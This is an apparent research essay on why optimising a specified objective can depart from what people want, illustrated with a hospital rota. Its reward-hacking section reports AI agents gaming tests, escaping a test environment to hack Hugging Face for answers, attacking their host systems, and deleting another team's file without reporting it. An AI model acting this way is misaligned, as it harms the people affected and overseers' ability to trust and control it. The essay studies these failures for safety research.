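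Capability and goals can be entangled, because learning can force a goal to change. Suppose that a system has a medieval physician's final goal of balancing its patients' four humours. As it learns biology, it discovers that the humours do not exist. It cannot simply keep its goal while improving its beliefs, because the goal was stated in terms that refer to nothing. It might go on to pursue health, or a certain ratio of body fluids, and biology does not determine which.

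If Taylor is right, Bostrom's picture of two independent axes is too simple, but the premise still holds. It requires only that capability does not determine a system's goal, and capability can influence the goal without determining it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the thesis does not apply to language models at all. He says that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, which makes evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". An animal's senses pick out what matters for its survival and ignore most of the rest. Any real intelligence needs such a filter, because an agent that set its values aside and evaluated every alternative by a single formula would never finish. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000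 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

On this account, language models avoid the explosion because they learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and human values shape what is plausible. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will hardly ever add "OK". Heylighen concludes that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, however intelligent it was.

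The argument about numbers would also imply that AlphaGo couldn't have succeeded. AlphaGo had the single goal of winning and faced far more possible games than any chess player, yet it played better than people without examining them all. It needed a filter, but it learned one suited to winning at Go. A filter for relevance doesn't have to contain human values, and even one learned from people can serve other ends, as when a fraudster uses an understanding of what matters to a victim.

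The claim about human writing is stronger because it describes how these models are made. It gives a reason to expect that their default answers will mostly respect common values, which counts against the claim that training *tends* to produce harmful goals. But it does not show that those values will remain after further training towards something else. Heylighen himself warns that the stronger the pressure to maximise one value, the more likely a system is to exploit loopholes in how that value is measured. He expects this to also make a model less useful, and regards it as a reason not to build such systems. However, reinforcement learning towards a score is now a standard part of building these models.

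### Why training need not instil its own objective

Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, but few of the people it produced want as many descendants as possible. They want food, company, sex and much else that used to go with having descendants, and many use contraception. Hubinger and four co-authors apply the same reasoning to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A trained model may itself work by searching for options that score well on some measure, which would make it a learned optimiser. Its measure can differ from the one used in training, as long as much the same behaviour scores well on both in the situations that occur in training.

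Average waiting time may be a poor measure of what the hospital wants, and a model trained on it may have learned to pursue a different goal. For example, if every simulated department in training had its shortest waits when most doctors were on the night shift, a model whose only goal was to fill the night shift would have earned a perfect score.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes a related point about reinforcement learning. Reward changes the model's weights by strengthening whatever computation led to a high-scoring output. It need not be something the model wants, though people often speak of it that way. If the computation was "put the most experienced doctor where patients arrive", the model becomes more likely to do that again, without needing to represent the reward or have it as a goal.

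This corrects a careless inference, but it does not rule out models that aim at reward. A model that knows it is in training and works out what the scorer will favour may score higher than one that follows a useful habit. Training would then strengthen the computation that predicts the scorer's preferences too. Determining which of these a given model has learned requires evidence other than high training scores, because both would produce them.

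Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed the difference between capability and goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generated new levels throughout training, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. Its ability carried over to the new levels, but its behaviour no longer served the rewarded purpose of reaching the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

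The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent earned it by getting the coin, as the researchers wanted. The agent failed because the training levels did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". Putting the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels helps, and the researchers could do this because they knew which two goals they had to separate. The makers of a system that plans hospital services would have to guess which of many features happened to go with good scores.

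### Do models have stable preferences?

So far "the system's goal" has meant a single, fixed goal. A standard argument for expecting highly trained agents to have such a goal starts with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They would pay a little to exchange B for A, A for C, and C for B, and would end up with the original item and less money. The argument is that training penalises this kind of waste, so enough training should produce agents whose choices maximise a consistent utility function. Tarsney is sceptical because training removes only the losses that occur during training and are large enough to affect the score.

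The evidence on current models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles like the one above. The share of cycles fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A single utility function also described the choices of larger models more accurately.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a harder test to outcomes from the same collection. They wrote each of 100 outcomes in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome, so the share of times it picks the outcome should never fall as the versions improve. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of comparisons with reasoning switched off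 and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%.

The test is strict enough that a drop from 50% to 48% at one step fails the whole comparison, so a pass rate of 58.6% is compatible with preferences that mostly go in the expected direction. But the results count against the idea that coherent values emerge as models grow, because the larger model was less consistent. They fit better with a model that has many overlapping tendencies than with one that has a single fixed ranking.

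### Steady pursuit or a "hot mess"

If a capable model fails, its failures might all serve some goal that nobody intended, or they might have little in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common by giving a model the same task many times. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the right answer. Variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error, so 0 means the model always fails in the same way and 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

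They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, on 500 programming tasks, and on questions about matters such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. They found three things:

- *Errors were more incoherent on tasks that made the models reason longer or take more actions.* This held on every kind of task. It also held for a single question, when they compared a model's longer attempts with its shorter ones, although both were right about equally often.
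- *Size had no consistent effect.* Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors became less coherent, but this trend was noisy.
- *Averaging attempts helped.* When they averaged the answers of several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts.

In a further experiment, they trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

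Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports this for long tasks. It reports that agents from 11 model families sometimes failed tasks they could do, because random choices gradually led them away from the approach that successful runs shared.

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherent". In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it hardly ever fails. He also argues that a small network misses the lowest point of a surface because it lacks ability, and that this has no bearing on whether a very capable system would have bad aims.

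One of the study's authors replied in the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The author apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and agreed that the term had caused confusion, but defended the research. The author argued that if a very capable model's few errors are mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursues will probably vary between copies and over time, which is safer than a consistent one. The author added that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

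That last reply holds only if the system misbehaves in most of its attempts. Take a programming task with one test, which the model's code passes in nine attempts out of ten. The error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so the incoherence is 90%. For a single test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, whatever the failed attempts have in common. If the model inserted the same deliberate flaw every tenth time, its errors would still count as 90% incoherent. A high value is therefore weak evidence against a hidden goal that a model pursues occasionally. The calculation does not explain the trend on long tasks, though, because models mostly scored worse on those, and on a single test a worse score means less incoherence.

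The comparison within single questions has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

In a later study, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) directly measured how often wrong answers match. The study used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, would be identical. For example, if six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those six are identical while the other two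 differ from them and from each other, the chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40%.

Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across both models and five sets of problems. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the remaining errors came from different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), reasoning and greater size both made Qwen3 models more consistent when the wording of a question changed, though the models remained quite unstable.

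These results are compatible because Hägele and colleagues compared more reasoning with less, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with none. A model that reasons may make fewer mistakes and repeat the ones it makes, yet still become erratic on the problems that take it longest. None of the studies observed a goal directly. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question eight times probably has a misconception, not an unwanted aim. The studies do make it unsafe to assume that today's models, or somewhat better ones, steadily pursue one fixed objective. They are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than Qwen3 or the 2025 models that Hägele and colleagues tested.

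### Optimisation without a goal inside the system

Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the part that comes from a model failing to do what training rewarded and the part that comes from training rewarding the wrong thing. They think their own tasks had little of the second part, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer. They expect variance and the first part of bias to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, leaving the difference between the training objective and what people wanted. In the revised version of their blog post, they therefore conclude that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking.

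The argument about uncheckable solutions does not require the system to have a fixed goal. Thompson's circuit evolved from random wirings that had no goal, and all the optimisation came from selection. Training optimises a model's weights in a similar way, whether or not the resulting model has a goal of its own.

The hospital's own choices can also favour a rota that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose that it uses an erratic model, which produces a sensible rota one time and a peculiar one the next, with no consistent aim. The hospital asks for a thousand rotas and keeps the one with the shortest average wait. The model's inconsistency makes this selection more powerful, because a thousand varied rotas are more likely to include an extreme one than a thousand near-copies are. If the extreme rota has a short average wait because patients gave up and went home, the hospital will still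 have chosen it, even though no part of the model aimed at that.

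## How a specified objective differs from what people want

The argument's third premise is that the specified objective, U, differs from the intended goal, V. This is hard to dispute when V is something as broad as good patient care. It is less clear how much harm the difference does, or whether people can make it small enough to ignore.

### What "shortest waiting time" leaves out

A written objective leaves out some of what people want because they do not yet know they want it. A manager may never have considered whether two newly qualified doctors should share a night shift until a rota puts them together. People know they want other things, but cannot easily measure them. A computer records how long each patient waits to see a doctor, but a missed diagnosis may come to light weeks later at another hospital.

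People's wants also conflict and change. Nurses want weekends off, but patients who get injured at weekends need care. Until someone decides how much weekend care to give up for time off, there is no single V to write down. In a flu epidemic, hospital staff may care more about isolating infectious patients than about speed, but a program with an objective written before the epidemic will keep minimising the wait.

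U only partly covers even the one want that the manager wrote down. As in the earlier comparison of two rotas, a rota with a shorter average wait can still leave one patient in ten waiting five hours, and U doesn't depend on whether that patient has had a stroke.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of when maximising a stand-in does harm, describes several ways a specified objective can differ from what people want. The objective can omit features that matter, such as rest. It can include the right features but weigh them wrongly, for example by counting a minute's wait the same for a stroke as for a sprained ankle. It can also measure something that only tends to accompany what people want.

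People value short waits largely as a means to health, and rewarding a means can lead an agent to abandon the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either reach a final goal or stay at an intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the agent must then spend about 1,000 steps earning nothing before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. If U also awards 5 points for each step at the intermediate stage, an agent that stays there earns about 50 times as much and never reaches the goal again.

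Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the general difficulty as compression. People care about many things, and training reduces them to one score. Very different behaviours can then score the same, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that looks like one. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation favours whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce.

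### Why omitted attributes can fall to their minimum

One might expect an optimiser to leave alone whatever U does not mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why it may use those things up instead. Their model makes four assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
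- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go.
- U depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.

Suppose that lowering one attribute always frees resources for raising another. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute that the specified objective, U, omits is then at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that U does count, and score higher, so the state would not have been the best one for U.

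For example, an emergency department's rota might have 12 staff hours a day to divide among seeing new patients, rest breaks and second checks on patients who are about to go home. The benefit of each use is the square root of its hours, so quadrupling the hours doubles the benefit. V is the sum of the three benefits, while U is only the benefit of seeing new patients.

| Hours on new patients | Hours of rest | Hours on second checks | U | V |
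|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.41 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

If the department starts in the first row, cutting waits raises V until the hours are equal. After that, V falls while U keeps rising to the last row.

Under the theorem about floors, the final state may not be bad, since people might care very little about the omitted attributes. A second theorem gives conditions for serious harm. It requires what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call compactness. Roughly, this means that for any level of V, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. When this holds, for every level of V, however bad, there is a floor low enough that maximising U eventually drives V down to that level or below.

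The result therefore depends heavily on the floors. If the law guaranteed three hours of rest and three of second checks, the optimiser would stop at the third row, where V would be 5.91, slightly better than at the start. Neth uses a similar case to argue that compactness is too weak to explain the harm, because it can hold while maximising U leaves people better off. He also considers it too strong, because it excludes any V with a lowest possible value, though a stand-in can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

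He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every achievable state where V is highest, some omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising U then cannot produce the best state.
- *Actual Balance:* some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising U then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

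Both conditions hold in the table when the floors are zero. Without any rest, the highest V the department can reach by splitting its 12 hours between the other two uses is 4.90, compared with 5.89 today. With the legal floors of three hours, only Minimal Balance holds. The department could cut rest to three hours, divide the other nine equally and reach a V of 5.97, so a rota at the floor isn't necessarily worse than today's. Maximising U doesn't produce the best rota, but it still produces a better one than today's.

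Neth's conditions are easier to accept than compactness, partly because Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, not numerical values. But the conditions describe only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there, and a hospital that stops optimising at the second row will not reach the outcome in the last row.

All these results also assume that the omitted attributes compete with U for resources, which is only partly true of a real hospital. If tired doctors work slowly, some rest shortens the queue, and the optimiser would keep that amount of rest. Courtesy that takes no time need not disappear either. The theorem applies best to attributes like second checks, which use staff hours and do little to shorten today's wait.

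### How rarely a simplified objective is safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when U can be simpler than V without ever conflicting with it. The paper compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. U and V are a *hackable* pair if one available policy scores higher than another on U but lower on V.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner's true reward, V, is 1 point for each clean room. If the specified reward, U, counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher on U and lower on V than another set. If U counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher on U than a clean bedroom and kitchen but lower on V.

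Whether it is safe to ignore differences in value also depends on the exact values. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, and U simply counts clean rooms. This is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. It stops being safe if the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, because U still gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

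Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose V gives 1 point for each room cleaned, while U gives 1 point each for only the attic and bedroom. A policy that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 on both U and V. Another policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, chosen at random, so it averages 0.9 on U and 1.9 on V. The first policy therefore scores higher on U, even though it is worse according to V.

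Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if U and V rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the robot to policies that score nearly as high as possible on U does not help. If the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always a U that is unhackable without meeting either condition. However, this U may not be a simplification of V, which would only ignore some of the distinctions V makes, and the designer still has to find it.

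The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single disagreement between U and V makes the pair hackable, even if no optimiser would come across it. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it does no harm if U undervalues that discovery. Hackability is therefore, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, the one the optimiser selects under a repaired U and a reference policy. Under its assumptions, the repaired U is not hackable over that pair. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the choice the optimiser actually makes.

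### How much an objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strongest claim of this kind. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The designer fixes U before the agent learns what its environment allows, and never changes it.
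- U scores only outcomes, and ignores the actions that led to them.
- The agent is capable enough to find the policy that scores highest on U.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good another is, or about which outcomes the agent can bring about.

"Catastrophe" is a technical term here for an average V below some threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is what an agent achieves when it knows nothing. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is roughly what a highly capable agent achieves when it pursues an arbitrary objective, such as a random function of its camera images. This agent's competence makes it dangerous, because it might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

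To keep V above the threshold, U must contain at least this much information about V:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome it aims at. D is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. D compares the threshold with the lower baseline and grows as the baseline approaches zero.

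We divide by p because the designer has to write U without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, U has to mark around a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to find one it can reach.

The bound depends heavily on D and p. With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. U then needs at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) if p is one in a million, and at least 290 gigabytes or so if p is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues expect U to need far more information in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that U might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured D or p for a real system.

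*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result as catastrophic performance "with high probability", but the theorem shows only that the average V falls below the threshold if U contains fewer bits than the bound.

The hardest assumption to accept is that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. A doctor who sees that a rota is dangerous because the night shift has no anaesthetist also knows that millions of other rotas are dangerous for the same reason. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, with all outcomes in a group equally good and p as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would hardly change, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

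But this cannot be true of every group. "The department runs much as it did last year" covers a huge number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always bring one of them about. With p close to 1, the bound shrinks to a few bits. The designer would still have to define "much as it did last year" in a way the agent could not stretch, but the theorem does not show that this takes an impossible amount of information.

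### Revising the objective and inferring what people mean

People usually revise an objective after writing it. In the first row of the rota table, extra time on new patients raises V by about 0.35 an hour, compared with 0.22 for rest or second checks, so waiting time is a sensible target at that point. By the second row the rates are equal, and the hospital should stop optimising or choose another target.

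Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes of this kind can keep improving V. At each stage, U has to contain the attributes where extra resources do the most good. The system must also waste nothing and change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond. Without the assumption that the system wastes nothing, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

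Neth objects that choosing the right attributes at each stage requires measuring all of them, and people used a stand-in because the attributes were hard to measure. He also considers a less demanding approach, in which people stop optimising whenever they notice things getting worse. This needs no exact measurements, but the harm may be delayed, and a rise in deaths might be due to flu rather than the rota.

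Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it. They consider continual updating a promising remedy, though their theorem does not cover it. Revising the objective is a good answer to the theorems, which mostly concern a fixed objective U, but it works less well for failures that nobody notices, including errors that human raters miss.

Another objection is that current AI models infer much of what people leave unsaid. If a manager asks a model for the rota with the shortest average wait, the model will probably assume that the rota should also obey the law on rest. It is guided by what it learned in training as well as by the request, whereas the theorems describe an optimiser that treats the request as its whole objective. But training had a specified objective too, and a model that can infer what people mean may still not act on it,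 so researchers have to measure how often it does.

Experimental results are also less uniform than those of the worst-case proofs. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others deliberately built imperfect objectives for nine settings and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the settings but not in the other four.

### Reward hacking in practice

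The best-known early case dates from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent's objective was the game's score, which its designers had taken as a measure of racing well. It steered in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

A much more serious case came in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

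That month the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published results from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if the rules banned it or it fell outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Models searched for solutions online, probed the test software and attacked systems outside the target, including the one they were running on.

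The most recent figures come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

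The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating varies enormously, which suggests that developers have considerable control over it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI reached a similar view, finding that training details substantially affect cheating and that capability alone does not explain it.

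The lowest rates are good news, but an average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. A model that cheated in one out of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. The tracker can count only cheating that Gray Swan's graders recognise. Its rates are not directly comparable with AISI's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

### A loophole or an unclear instruction

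These definitions assume that someone can tell cheating from a reasonable reading of the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, questions this with a chess experiment on OpenAI's model Astra. The instructions said the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and only a win would score. A strong chess program, Stockfish, was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not mention it in its final report.

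Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. He added a link to a definition of "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention chess programs or forbid anything. Astra then played five games, read the definition at the start of each, and lost all five without using Stockfish.

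He then looked for the shortest wording that worked. He tried 41 versions three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. When the instructions said "own reasoning" instead of "ability", Astra used Stockfish in one game out of ten. With three short linked definitions that mentioned reasoning, it used Stockfish in none. With a definition that read only "Your own knowledge", it used Stockfish in three.

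These are small samples. If Astra's true rate of using Stockfish after the first clarification were 45%, five games in a row without it would happen about one time in 20. But the change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, and the later games support the same conclusion.

Only a win scored, but Astra gave up nearly every chance of winning once the instructions made clear what the test was for. An agent that cared only about the score would have used Stockfish anyway. Astra's earlier silence about the program is harder to interpret, because a player who thought the program was allowed would have had no reason to hide it, but also no particular reason to mention it.

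The two cases differ in the information available to the system. With an unclear instruction, the system can't reliably infer which reading people intend, and a neutral clarification should stop the behaviour. With a loophole, it has enough information to infer that people would object, but it goes ahead. The agent that deleted another team's file looks more like a loophole case, since few people would read "free up space" as permission to delete work in use. The boat-racing agent fits neither case, because it had a score and no instructions to interpret.

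Asking a system whether it cheated is not enough to find out. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action had been allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood.

Whether the system understood what people wanted makes no difference to the theorems, because Skalse and colleagues define hackability by how U and V rank policies. A rota that exhausts the nurses is equally bad either way. The remedies differ, however, because better wording can fix a misunderstanding but may not deter a system that already knows people would object. Hoang's result weakens the claim that Astra knowingly cheated, but it supports the premise that written instructions leave out things people want, since the people who wrote "your ability" had omitted something that seemed too obvious to state.

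In a reply to the post, Brendan Long pointed out that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, whereas someone with a practical task needs to know beforehand that the system will do what they intend. Hoang could also see in every game whether Astra had used Stockfish, but a hospital that tried 41 versions of its request would need a way to tell which of the resulting rotas were good for patients.

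## Optimisation pressure

The argument's fourth premise is that more optimisation pressure exploits the difference between U and V. Testing this premise requires a way to measure pressure and an account of how V changes as pressure rises.

### Bits of selection

Yudkowsky proposes a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the options that were available before anyone selected, and find the share that score at least as well as the chosen one. If that share is 1/2ᵇ, the choice took b bits of selection:

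b = log₂(1/share)

Choosing something from the top half of the options takes one bit of optimisation, and from the top 1/1,024 takes ten. The best of n random options usually lies near the top 1/n, so every doubling of n adds about one bit. Picking the best of ten rotas takes about 3.3 bits, the best of a thousand about 10, and the best of a trillion about 40.

The number of bits depends on which options count as available. In the earlier example, only one in a trillion trillion possible rotas met the staffing minimum. A rota that meets the minimum therefore represents 80 bits when compared with every possible rota, but none when compared only with the rotas a manager would consider. Yudkowsky notes that people judge solutions against the options they would consider themselves, so they give little credit for one that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it.

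Readers of the essay objected that the measure ignores how many options a search tried and how much work each trial took. One reader suggested keeping *power*, the improbability of the result, separate from *effort*, the work that went into it. A clever procedure might find a one-in-a-billion rota after scoring a few thousand, whereas random sampling would need to score about a billion. A search that takes little work can therefore apply as much pressure as one that takes a lot, so a developer's computing bill is a poor guide to the pressure applied.

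### KL divergence

Training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs instead of choosing one option from a list, and researchers usually measure the change with KL divergence. If Q(x) is the probability of output x before training or selection, and P(x) is its probability afterwards, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

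Suppose a hospital keeps only the top thousandth of a model's rotas and picks one of them at random. Each rota it keeps becomes 1,000 times more probable, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. This equals about 10 bits, so the two measures give the same value.

Best-of-n gives a slightly lower figure because the best of 1,000 rotas is not always in the top thousandth. Let u be the share of all rotas that the winner beats. Before selection, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the winner, its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 rotas must all score lower. Putting this into the formula gives

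KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If some rotas have equal scores, KL can be lower, so the expression is strictly an upper limit.

KL measures every change in a model's outputs, including changes unrelated to the score. A model that learned to list nurses in alphabetical order would move a long way from its starting behaviour without making its rotas any faster. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement. KL is therefore useful for tracking one method as it optimises harder, but not for comparing the pressure that different methods apply.

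### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which paid programmers for each line of code. The number of lines then had even less to do with how much useful work the programmers did.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen:

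- *Regressional.* An inexact measure is partly goal and partly error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error in its favour. No choice of measure avoids this unless the measure is exact.
- *Extremal.* The measure tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among extreme ones. In rotas that hospitals have actually used, short waits and good care may go together because both improve when enough doctors are on duty. A search through trillions of untried rotas may reach one with a short average wait because half the patients leave.
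- *Causal.* Someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with different goals exploits the measure, as in the story, possibly untrue, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart tends to appear at the lowest levels of optimisation, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial kinds. If so, a measure can look safe in a low-pressure test because the test has exposed it only to the mildest kind of failure. The regressional kind is also the easiest to calculate.

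### The best of a thousand

Suppose each rota's U is its V plus an independent error, and both V and the error follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The hospital draws n rotas and keeps the one with the highest U.

With these assumptions, a rota with a score of u has an expected V of

u × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1, so on average half of a high score is real and half is error. The best of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24. U is more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best U averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. The winner's V averages half of that, about 2.3. If the hospital could select by V itself, it would get 3.2.

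| Rotas drawn | U of the winner | V of the winner | V if selecting by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

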